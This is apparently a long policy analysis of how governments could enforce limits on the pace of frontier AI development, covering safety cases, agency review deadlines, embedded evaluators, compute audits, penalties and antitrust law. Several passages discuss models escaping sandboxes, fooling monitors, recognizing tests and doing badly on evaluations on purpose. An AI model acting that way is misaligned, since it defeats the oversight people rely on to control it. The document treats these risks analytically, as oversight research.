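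A pacing scheme could not work under that standard. The point of slowing down is to act before a danger is imminent, so a lab that challenged its 90-day wait would nearly always win. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to write them into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied with this reply. He understood that a draft bill is not a company's ideal law, but he took this one as a sign of the compromise Anthropic would accept. Amodei's outline six weeks later was much stronger, but it was a set of principles, not a bill.

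### What a safety case can show

To persuade the agency, the lab would probably submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see where the argument is weak.

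Here the main claim might be that the lab can use its model for AI research for six months without losing control of it. The lab could argue that the model cannot break out of its sandbox, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could then shut it down before it caused serious damage. If each safeguard fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a model that can break out of the sandbox is probably also better than most at fooling the monitors. If the other two safeguards each fail half the time once the sandbox has failed, the chance of losing control is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times higher. A reviewer therefore has to examine how safeguards might fail together as well as how good each one is.

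Test results also give a reviewer only limited assurance. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 3,000 independent trials, a reviewer can be about 95% confident that it tries less than once in a thousand runs, because 0.999^3000 is about 5%. But if the lab runs the model 100,000 times a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 attempts a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the real work and that the model behaves the same way in both, which becomes less safe to assume as models get better at recognizing tests.

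When a model is more capable than any tested before, some claims about it are more reliable than others. A reviewer can check whether the sandbox has an internet connection and whether staff can cut off the model's computing power, and these facts do not depend much on how capable the model is. Showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder, because the testers have to think of the ability and get the model to use it. A claim that monitors would catch the model is weak if the lab tested the monitors only against people and older models that are worse at deception.

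A safety case for such a model can therefore justify a small expansion of its use better than a large one. The agency could let the lab use the model with 5% of its research compute and no internet access, then examine a month of records before allowing more. Embedded evaluators could check those records against what they saw inside the lab. Good behavior under tight restrictions would be imperfect evidence of how the model would behave with more freedom, so each expansion would need its own review.

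### Blocking a model or only reporting on it

Some proposed reviewers could not stop a model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposes federal regulation built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's center for testing AI. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

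OpenAI's framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, has the same title as a commentary on it by Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published on June 18. Khan reprinted the framework's text and commented on each provision. She compared the proposed evaluation to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement. She thought this would work for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, since neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo one.

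A reviewer who can only report has some advantages. OpenAI did not want a single institutional gatekeeper, and Khan agrees that keeping a government censor out of the decision is a legitimate aim. Evaluators may also be franker if their doubts do not automatically delay a company by months. A published warning still puts some pressure on a company, because it would have a hard time explaining to customers or a jury why it ignored the warning.

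But in the invented case, the lab could use its new model in March without any evaluation, because OpenAI's requirement covers public releases. OpenAI's framework does call for outside assessors to examine powerful models used inside labs and progress toward recursive self-improvement, and to report to CAISI. Policymakers could use those reports to decide whether to slow development, and OpenAI wrote that no single lab or company should decide the pace. So the framework could supply evidence for a limit, but someone else would have to impose it. The evidence may also be slow to arrive because, as Khan notes, neither loss of control nor recursive self-improvement has an accepted measure. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the measures with the labs, which she thinks would give the labs lasting influence over what counts as dangerous.

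Other proposals in Congress would give a review more force. The FRONTIER Act, summarized in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would require independent audits of the most advanced developers and, according to Bot Mutiny, let the government stop the deployment of risky models. Representative Sam Liccardo's bill relies on liability instead. If a model meets what CAISI considers the industry's best safety practices for a type of risk, it would earn protection from liability under state law for that risk. A lab could still release a model that fell short, but without that protection. This could change a lab's behavior if a company could pay for the likely harm, but it would do much less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to compensate.

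### What happens when the reviewer is late

Suppose the labs submit ten models every 90 days and CAISI can evaluate only four. Under OpenAI's rule, the labs can release the other six without a completed evaluation. Khan objects that this makes the requirement weakest when the agency is most overloaded. If the models have to wait instead, the queue grows by six every 90 days. After a year, about 24 models would be waiting, and CAISI would need another year and a half to evaluate them even if the labs submitted nothing more.

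Khan suggests funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would help with a temporary rush, but it cannot fix a permanent shortage of staff. In the example, the queue would keep growing and the labs would get automatic permission a few weeks later. Money alone may not fix the shortage either. Khan estimates that a House draft would give CAISI about $100 million a year, and IFP recommends at least $84 million, but the people who can evaluate frontier models can earn far more at the labs.

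The law could also treat delays differently depending on who causes them. If a lab withholds a test result, the law could pause the agency's deadline until the lab hands the result over. If the agency has everything it asked for and still misses the deadline, it could get one extension and then have to decide and give its reasons. Neither side would gain by stalling, though an agency forced to decide might still decide badly.

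### Evidence from drug approval

Officials and labs have both compared AI review to drug approval. The Civitas Institute reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said models might need to go through a process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before general release. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Amodei compares AI to drugs, cars and airplanes.

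A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a missed review deadline has the opposite effect from the one OpenAI proposed. The application stays "in limbo", and Pink Sheet's *Avoiding Drug Review Limbo* describes companies asking the agency for at least a new target date. But keeping a drug off the market until it is approved may not protect the quality of the review. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has agreed to targets for how quickly it completes them. By 2008, it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months.

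In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, published a study with Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and Carpenter published a correction that July. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five of the FDA's severe "black box" warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many too.

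The corrected percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The gap between the percentages is roughly three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but with so few cases, a handful of mistakes can change the result substantially. The correction reduced the ratio between the groups from nearly five to about three. Other differences between the drugs could also explain the gap. For example, a drug with ambiguous trial results might both take longer to review and be more dangerous, regardless of the deadline.

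Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this analysis contained clear data errors and omitted obvious confounding variables. They found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant when they used cleaner data and included those variables. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but the criticism may still be right. Whether deadlines led to worse approvals remains unsettled.

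There is better evidence, from Carpenter and colleagues, that decisions pile up just before deadlines. An FDA deputy director who criticized the 2008 study also said that the agency approves most new drugs at or just before the deadline. The explanation Carpenter and colleagues propose would apply to an AI agency too. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and Congress can punish it quickly by cutting funds, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. They add that deadlines could still do more good than harm if faster decisions help enough people.

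The comparison with drugs fails in several ways that matter for pacing. A drug does nothing until someone takes it, whereas a lab can use a model for research long before it asks to sell it. A model, unlike a drug, may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better. The FDA can withdraw a harmful drug and prevent further injuries, but withdrawing a model would not bring back copies that had escaped or erase its influence on a successor. The corrected study covered 314 drugs approved over more than a decade, while an AI agency would review a few models from about five labs and have little chance to learn from its mistakes before the models changed.

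### Limits that never end and reviews that never say no

Officials have a reason to keep limits in place, because one who lifts a limit just before a disaster will be blamed, while one who keeps an unnecessary limit probably won't. Drug regulation suggests this worry is realistic. In the 1950s, the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008), but the process slowed as the agency added checks after thalidomide and other failures. By 1991 the average review took 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. It fell to 19 months by 2001 under agreed review targets. As the Mercatus Center points out, strict review can deprive patients of useful treatments, while lax review can let unsafe ones through.

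The fear of lax review is just as reasonable. Ramachandran (2022) complained to a House committee that the FDA had approved an Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, despite safety concerns from its own independent advisers. An AI reviewer could face even more pressure, since a few very large companies would have billions of dollars at stake in each decision. Under Anthropic's draft bill, labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would not need a license, and Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator who keeps finding problems may lose clients, even if their payment does not depend on the results.

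An expiry date helps with the first fear. If the limit in the invented case ended on July 1 unless the agency renewed it, officials would have to defend it in public to keep it in place. The burden of proof could fall on the lab for the first six months and on the government at each renewal. However, time alone does not make a model safer or the evidence clearer, and a government distracted by an election might let a useful limit lapse. A law could guard against such a lapse by requiring the agency to decide before the limit expires and extending the limit by 30 days if it doesn't.

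Tightening a limit may take longer than lifting it. Khan notes that an American agency revising binding requirements normally has to publish the change, take comments and give its reasons. These steps protect well against favoritism, but they could outlast the model that prompted the change. Congress could avoid some of the delay by setting a range in advance, such as 60 to 180 days for a waiting period, and letting the agency adjust the limit within that range if it states its evidence.

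Appeals raise the same problem of timing. If an appeal suspends the limit, a lab can escape a 90-day wait by suing. If the limit stays in force, the wait may be over before a court rules, and a lab that was right will have lost the time. A technical panel could rule within two or three weeks, and a court could later check whether the agency had followed the law and considered the evidence. Anthropic's draft would instead have a judge decide the technical questions from scratch. That protects a company from an unfair agency, but few judges are well placed to decide whether a sandbox will contain a model.

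### Emergencies

Anthropic had a recent reason to want protection from officials. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by shutting off the models for every customer. The Commerce Department then reviewed the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*) and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

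This limit was on access, not the pace of development, but it shows that the government can act within a day and lift a restriction within weeks. It is a poor model for how to make such decisions. Bot Mutiny quotes Politico's description of "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and Anthropic's executives. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit has sued the administration for information about what the nonprofit calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models.

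An agency does need some way to act before a full review, because it should not have to wait for a safety case if a model begins attacking outside computers. IFP warns that without preparation, public pressure after serious harm could lead to draconian measures, but it also warns against creating powers that officials are likely to misuse. A short emergency order would address both concerns. American federal courts have a similar tool, the temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue without hearing the other side. It normally lasts at most 14 days, and a judge can extend it once for good cause. Under such a rule, the June order would have lapsed on the 26th unless the government had given a judge a good reason to continue it.

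## How compliance would be checked

Anyone could see that Anthropic had obeyed the June order, because its customers lost access to the models. But most limits on the pace of development would apply to work that only a lab's staff can see. To enforce them, a regulator would have to know which models exist inside each lab, what the lab uses them for, and how it divides its computing power, though the details would depend on the limit.

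| Limit | What the regulator has to know | How a lab could break it quietly |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | When each model finished training, and what staff have used it for since | Let a few researchers use the new model early |
| Ceiling on models used for AI research | Which models researchers use, and how capable each one is | Leave a model off the list, or train it to do badly on tests |
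| Research compute cap | What every large job on the lab's chips was for | Label research as customer service or safety work |
| Block on training | Whether a large training run is going on anywhere | Split the run up, or rent chips from another company |
| Block on release | Whether customers can use the model | Hardly possible |

Once a model is on the market, anyone can pay to use it, test it and compare it with the lab's description, but a model that stays inside the lab may leave no evidence elsewhere. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that when METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, one of its most useful pieces of information was the date each model became available to most of the company's staff. No outsider could have worked out those dates for models that Anthropic never released.

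Checking compliance also requires knowing what a model is used for, not only that it exists, because the same model might help with both safety and capability research. A log can record who used it and when, but somebody has to read the work to decide what it was for. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice.

Evaluators who see only the finished model miss most of this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because its causes arose much earlier in development. Apollo concluded that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

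### Inspectors inside the lab

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Dozens of government examiners work on site at the largest American banks. They read internal records, question staff and can order the bank to fix problems they find. The bank has no right to send them away. The examiners normally keep their findings confidential, which encourages banks to be frank but prevents the public from judging the examiners' work.

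Even examiners with all these powers can fail. In its review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Inspectors therefore need backing from someone willing to act on their findings.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators the access but not the legal authority. It announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

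Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give considerably less access than that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement in which each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

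The terms differ between assessors. The nonprofit lab Transluce has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

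| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Company veto over reports | No | No, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redactions | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Confidential information |
| Unreleased models | METR has published conclusions about them | Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |

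The rule about unreleased models would matter a great deal under a pacing scheme, because a breach of a waiting period is likely to involve a model that the lab has not yet released. If Transluce found such a breach, it could tell the safety committee of OpenAI's board, which receives its unredacted findings, but it could not publish its findings about the model. The committee has some power. Its chair said during the Altman trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI. The campaign still doubts that the board is independent enough.

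Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Employees who are not on a pre-approved list can contact the assessors, but Apollo must then bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a fair reason to start small, but an employee who wants to report a broken limit is unlikely to do so if OpenAI has to be involved.

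### Can the evaluators be trusted, and are there enough of them?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The paper also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

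METR's record is a partial answer. Anthropic gives METR free use of its models for the work but doesn't pay it, and METR has criticized the company in public. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. But both times METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it told Anthropic to stop.

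The best evidence for embedded access is that METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. If a law set its trigger at a factor of two, someone reading only the public version could have thought Anthropic was comfortably below the trigger when the private figures put it very close.

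METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. The company could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and such information can include most of what an outsider needs to check the conclusion.

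In September, METR's Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that published evidence lets other scientists tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She also thinks that talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because the companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to relying on safety cases, but a weaker one to waiting periods and compute caps, because an inspector with the right records can test a claim such as "No one used this model for capability research before May 30."

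The more immediate problem is a shortage of staff. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also worked from records, but did not try the unreleased models itself. A team of that size can answer one big question in a quarter, but it cannot watch what Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees and far more AI agents do every day.

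Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Using one inspector for every lab makes the results easier to compare, but any type of problem METR overlooks would then go unnoticed across the whole industry.

More funding could bring in more evaluators. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. If all frontier developers paid a fee to a public body that assigned the inspectors, labs could not choose their own.

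### Counting compute

Chips are easy to count, which makes a research compute cap look like the easiest limit to check, but it is hard to decide what each chip was doing. Suppose a lab has one cluster of 10,000 identical chips and assigns 6,000 to customers, 3,000 to experiments and 1,000 to safety work. It reports that 30% of its compute goes to capability research.

An inspector then checks how the lab used the 6,000 customer chips, averaged over a day. Customers used only 3,000 of them. Another 600 ran AI agents for the lab's own researchers, 1,200 generated training data at night, when demand was low, and 1,200 sat idle. The inspector also finds that half of the safety work made the next model more capable. Each finding changes the research share.

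| What counts as capability research | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned to experiments | 3,000 of 10,000 | 30% |
| Also training data made on customer chips | 4,200 of 10,000 | 42% |
| Also agents working for the lab's researchers | 4,800 of 10,000 | 48% |
| Also safety work that improves the next model | 5,300 of 10,000 | 53% |
| The same work, leaving out idle chips | 5,300 of 8,800 | 60% |

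The share doubles, although every number the lab reported was true. Under a 40% cap, the lab complies only by the first method. If idle chips count toward the total, the lab could also lower its share from 53% to 40% by adding 3,250 chips and leaving them switched off. A law therefore has to define the total as well as the research, preferably by the operations the chips perform, and it has to include chips that a lab rents elsewhere.

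The agents are the hardest part to check, and their number will grow as labs automate more research. Answering a customer's question about code uses the chips in nearly the same way as writing code for the next model. The AI Futures Project would have auditors check that work labeled as customer service goes to outside customers, and that the lab does not train on the results.

Auditors can detect mislabeling without reading everything. If a lab has mislabeled 1% of its chip-hours, an auditor who examines 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of picking at least one mislabeled chip-hour, since 0.99^100 is about 37%. With 5% mislabeled, the chance is over 99%. These figures assume the auditor always recognizes research. If the auditor recognizes only one in ten of the mislabeled chip-hours examined, the chance of detecting 5% mislabeling falls to 39%, so a regulator gains a lot from hiring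 people who understand the work.

IFP wants CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to lead a consortium with industry to develop better tools, including a fully verifiable data center. Hardware that keeps a trustworthy record of the computations it runs would reduce the need to believe a lab's labels, and would help even more between countries that refuse to admit each other's inspectors.

### The White House Accord

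American companies have also jointly promised to let outsiders check their work. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

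The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

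All of this remains voluntary. Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date, and the vice president presented the Accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The auditors will be in place before the minimum standards are, so at first they may have little to audit against except each company's own rules.

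Each company also hires its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes what she considers a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. It is a good question, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance. OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If they do, a company can satisfy the Accord while tightly restricting its assessors' access.

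The Accord could still help a future pacing scheme because it gets six rival companies used to outside auditors, but those auditors have no shared limit on the pace of AI development to enforce.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

State laws already impose some binding duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

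These laws address danger rather than speed. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if this makes a catastrophe more likely. A lab that quietly used a new model ten days too early would normally have no incident to report. But SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, the wait would be enforceable until the company published a revision.

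Whistleblowers can reveal things that incident reports don't cover. SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who schedules computing jobs may have weaker protection despite knowing more about how the compute is used. IFP wants Congress to pass federal whistleblower protections and incident-reporting rules. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a compute rule without auditors, if the penalties are harsh.

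Employees may be likely to report a large breach today, because many of them would know about it. Suppose 50 employees know, and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. If AI agents take over most of the work and only five people know, the chance drops to 14%. Automated research therefore weakens this check just when a pacing scheme would need it most, and a regulator would have to rely more on records and inspectors.

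### How large a penalty has to be

The chance of detection also determines how large a penalty has to be. Suppose that breaking a waiting period is worth $200 million to a lab and the fine is $500 million. If the regulator discovers half of all breaches and can prove half of those in court, the lab pays the fine only one time in four. Its expected penalty is therefore $125 million, and breaking the rule leaves it $75 million better off on average.

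To deter a breach, the fine has to exceed *G*/*p*, where *G* is the gain from the breach and *p* is the chance of having to pay. Here that means more than $800 million. With the same one-in-four chance, a fine of $1 million would deter only breaches worth less than $250,000, which is very little to a company that spends billions on compute. If only five people know about the breach and a regulator depends entirely on them, *p* is at most 14%, and the fine has to be at least seven times the gain.

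A regulator could impose the penalty in time instead of money. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait delayed the next model by 20 days, so a lab that ignored the wait would gain 20 days. If the chance of punishment were one in four, the penalty would have to delay the lab by more than 80 days to deter this. The regulator would not have to estimate what a lead is worth in dollars, which could be an enormous amount if the lab expects the winner to dominate the industry. But a time penalty works only if the regulator finds the breach while the lab still has a lead to lose.

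Raising *p* is usually better than raising the fine. A judge will hesitate to impose an $800 million penalty if the lab and the inspector can honestly arrive at research shares of 30% and 60%. Clear definitions make a breach easier to prove and protect a careful lab from ruin over an accounting dispute.

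## The legal powers a slowdown needs

Rules and penalties like these have to come from a government, because labs that agreed to them by contract could be breaking US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between businesses that restrain trade. Anthropic could adopt its 14-day wait without asking anyone because it was acting alone, but Anthropic and OpenAI would take a serious legal risk if they promised each other the same wait.

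### How antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Price fixing is the best-known example, and agreeing to limit output is another. If three carmakers agreed not to release a new model for a year, they could not defend themselves by arguing that the old models were good enough. A pact among labs to hold back new models looks much the same on paper.

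In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, writes that the legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the slowdown. The risk is small if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, and large if the labs sign a formal agreement. As a compromise, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and tell the labs when to stop. That would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products. The underlying problem is that a pause needs commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, all of which help a plaintiff prove there was an agreement.

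The pacing framework that state lawmakers asked for in September is legally risky for labs. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wanted it to be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". They said they were not offering it as a replacement for government action, but their letter could not legally protect a lab that did as they asked.

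The main obstacle to a court making an exception for safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a job, and the society argued that cheap bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition is too dangerous in its case. The July signatories make more or less that argument about AI.

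Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. The second reason distinguishes AI less than it seems to, because a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the harm is a real difference, but no court has ruled on whether it matters.

Labs would have a better chance of defending an agreement on safety standards that slows them down only as a side effect. Courts often apply the rule of reason to industry standards, so a shared rule about how to secure a test environment would be fairly easy to defend even if it delayed each lab by a month. A promise to wait 60 days regardless of test results would be much harder to defend. Altman's version of pacing, in which a lab slows down for as long as its safety work takes, is therefore legally safer than a fixed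 wait if labs have to agree on it themselves.

### The lawsuit over September's statements

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products, and they are asking for an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). If ten million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a jury found that the slowdown had made the service worth 5% less, the damages would be $120 million, tripled to $360 million.

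The plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

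According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

The case looks weak on the evidence so far. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that companies acted alike. Musk's "Dario is right" did not commit his company to anything. The weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed are better evidence of an agreement, but companies can talk without agreeing to slow down. Even a weak case can take years and make lawyers cautious about the companies' next conversation.

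An offer to limit competition can create legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to offer his only major rival an end to a price war. In June, Anthropic made a statement with a similar form, saying it would expect to slow down if other labs verifiably did the same. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic also asked governments for a way to make such a slowdown possible.

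This uncertainty may already be affecting safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint safety evaluation in 2025 covered only publicly released models. An analysis of the evaluation, cited by the International Center for Law and Economics, suggested that antitrust concerns may constrain joint work on unreleased models, which matter most for pacing.

### Lawful ways to slow down together

Companies may jointly ask the government for almost any law, including one that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this protection from antitrust law in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). It probably covers the July statement, which asks the US government for help, and both companies' calls for regulation. But it protects only the request, not joint action by the companies to carry it out. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990),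 lawyers who represented poor defendants had together stopped taking cases until the city of Washington raised their fees. The Court held that their boycott was illegal even though it was meant to influence the government. Labs can therefore lobby together for a 60-day wait, but they would risk breaking antitrust law if they began one together while they lobbied.

The Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance on which kinds of safety agreement they would judge by the rule of reason. In 2026 they opened an inquiry into agreements among competitors, and several groups asked them to cover AI safety. Guidance would reassure the labs about federal prosecutors, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*.

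A state can also protect an agreement from federal antitrust law. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the state must clearly adopt the restriction as its own policy and actively supervise it. In 2015, the Supreme Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board, a state agency that had told people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, because practicing dentists controlled the board and the state did not supervise it. A pacing board run by the labs would have the same problem unless state officials reviewed each limit and could reject it.

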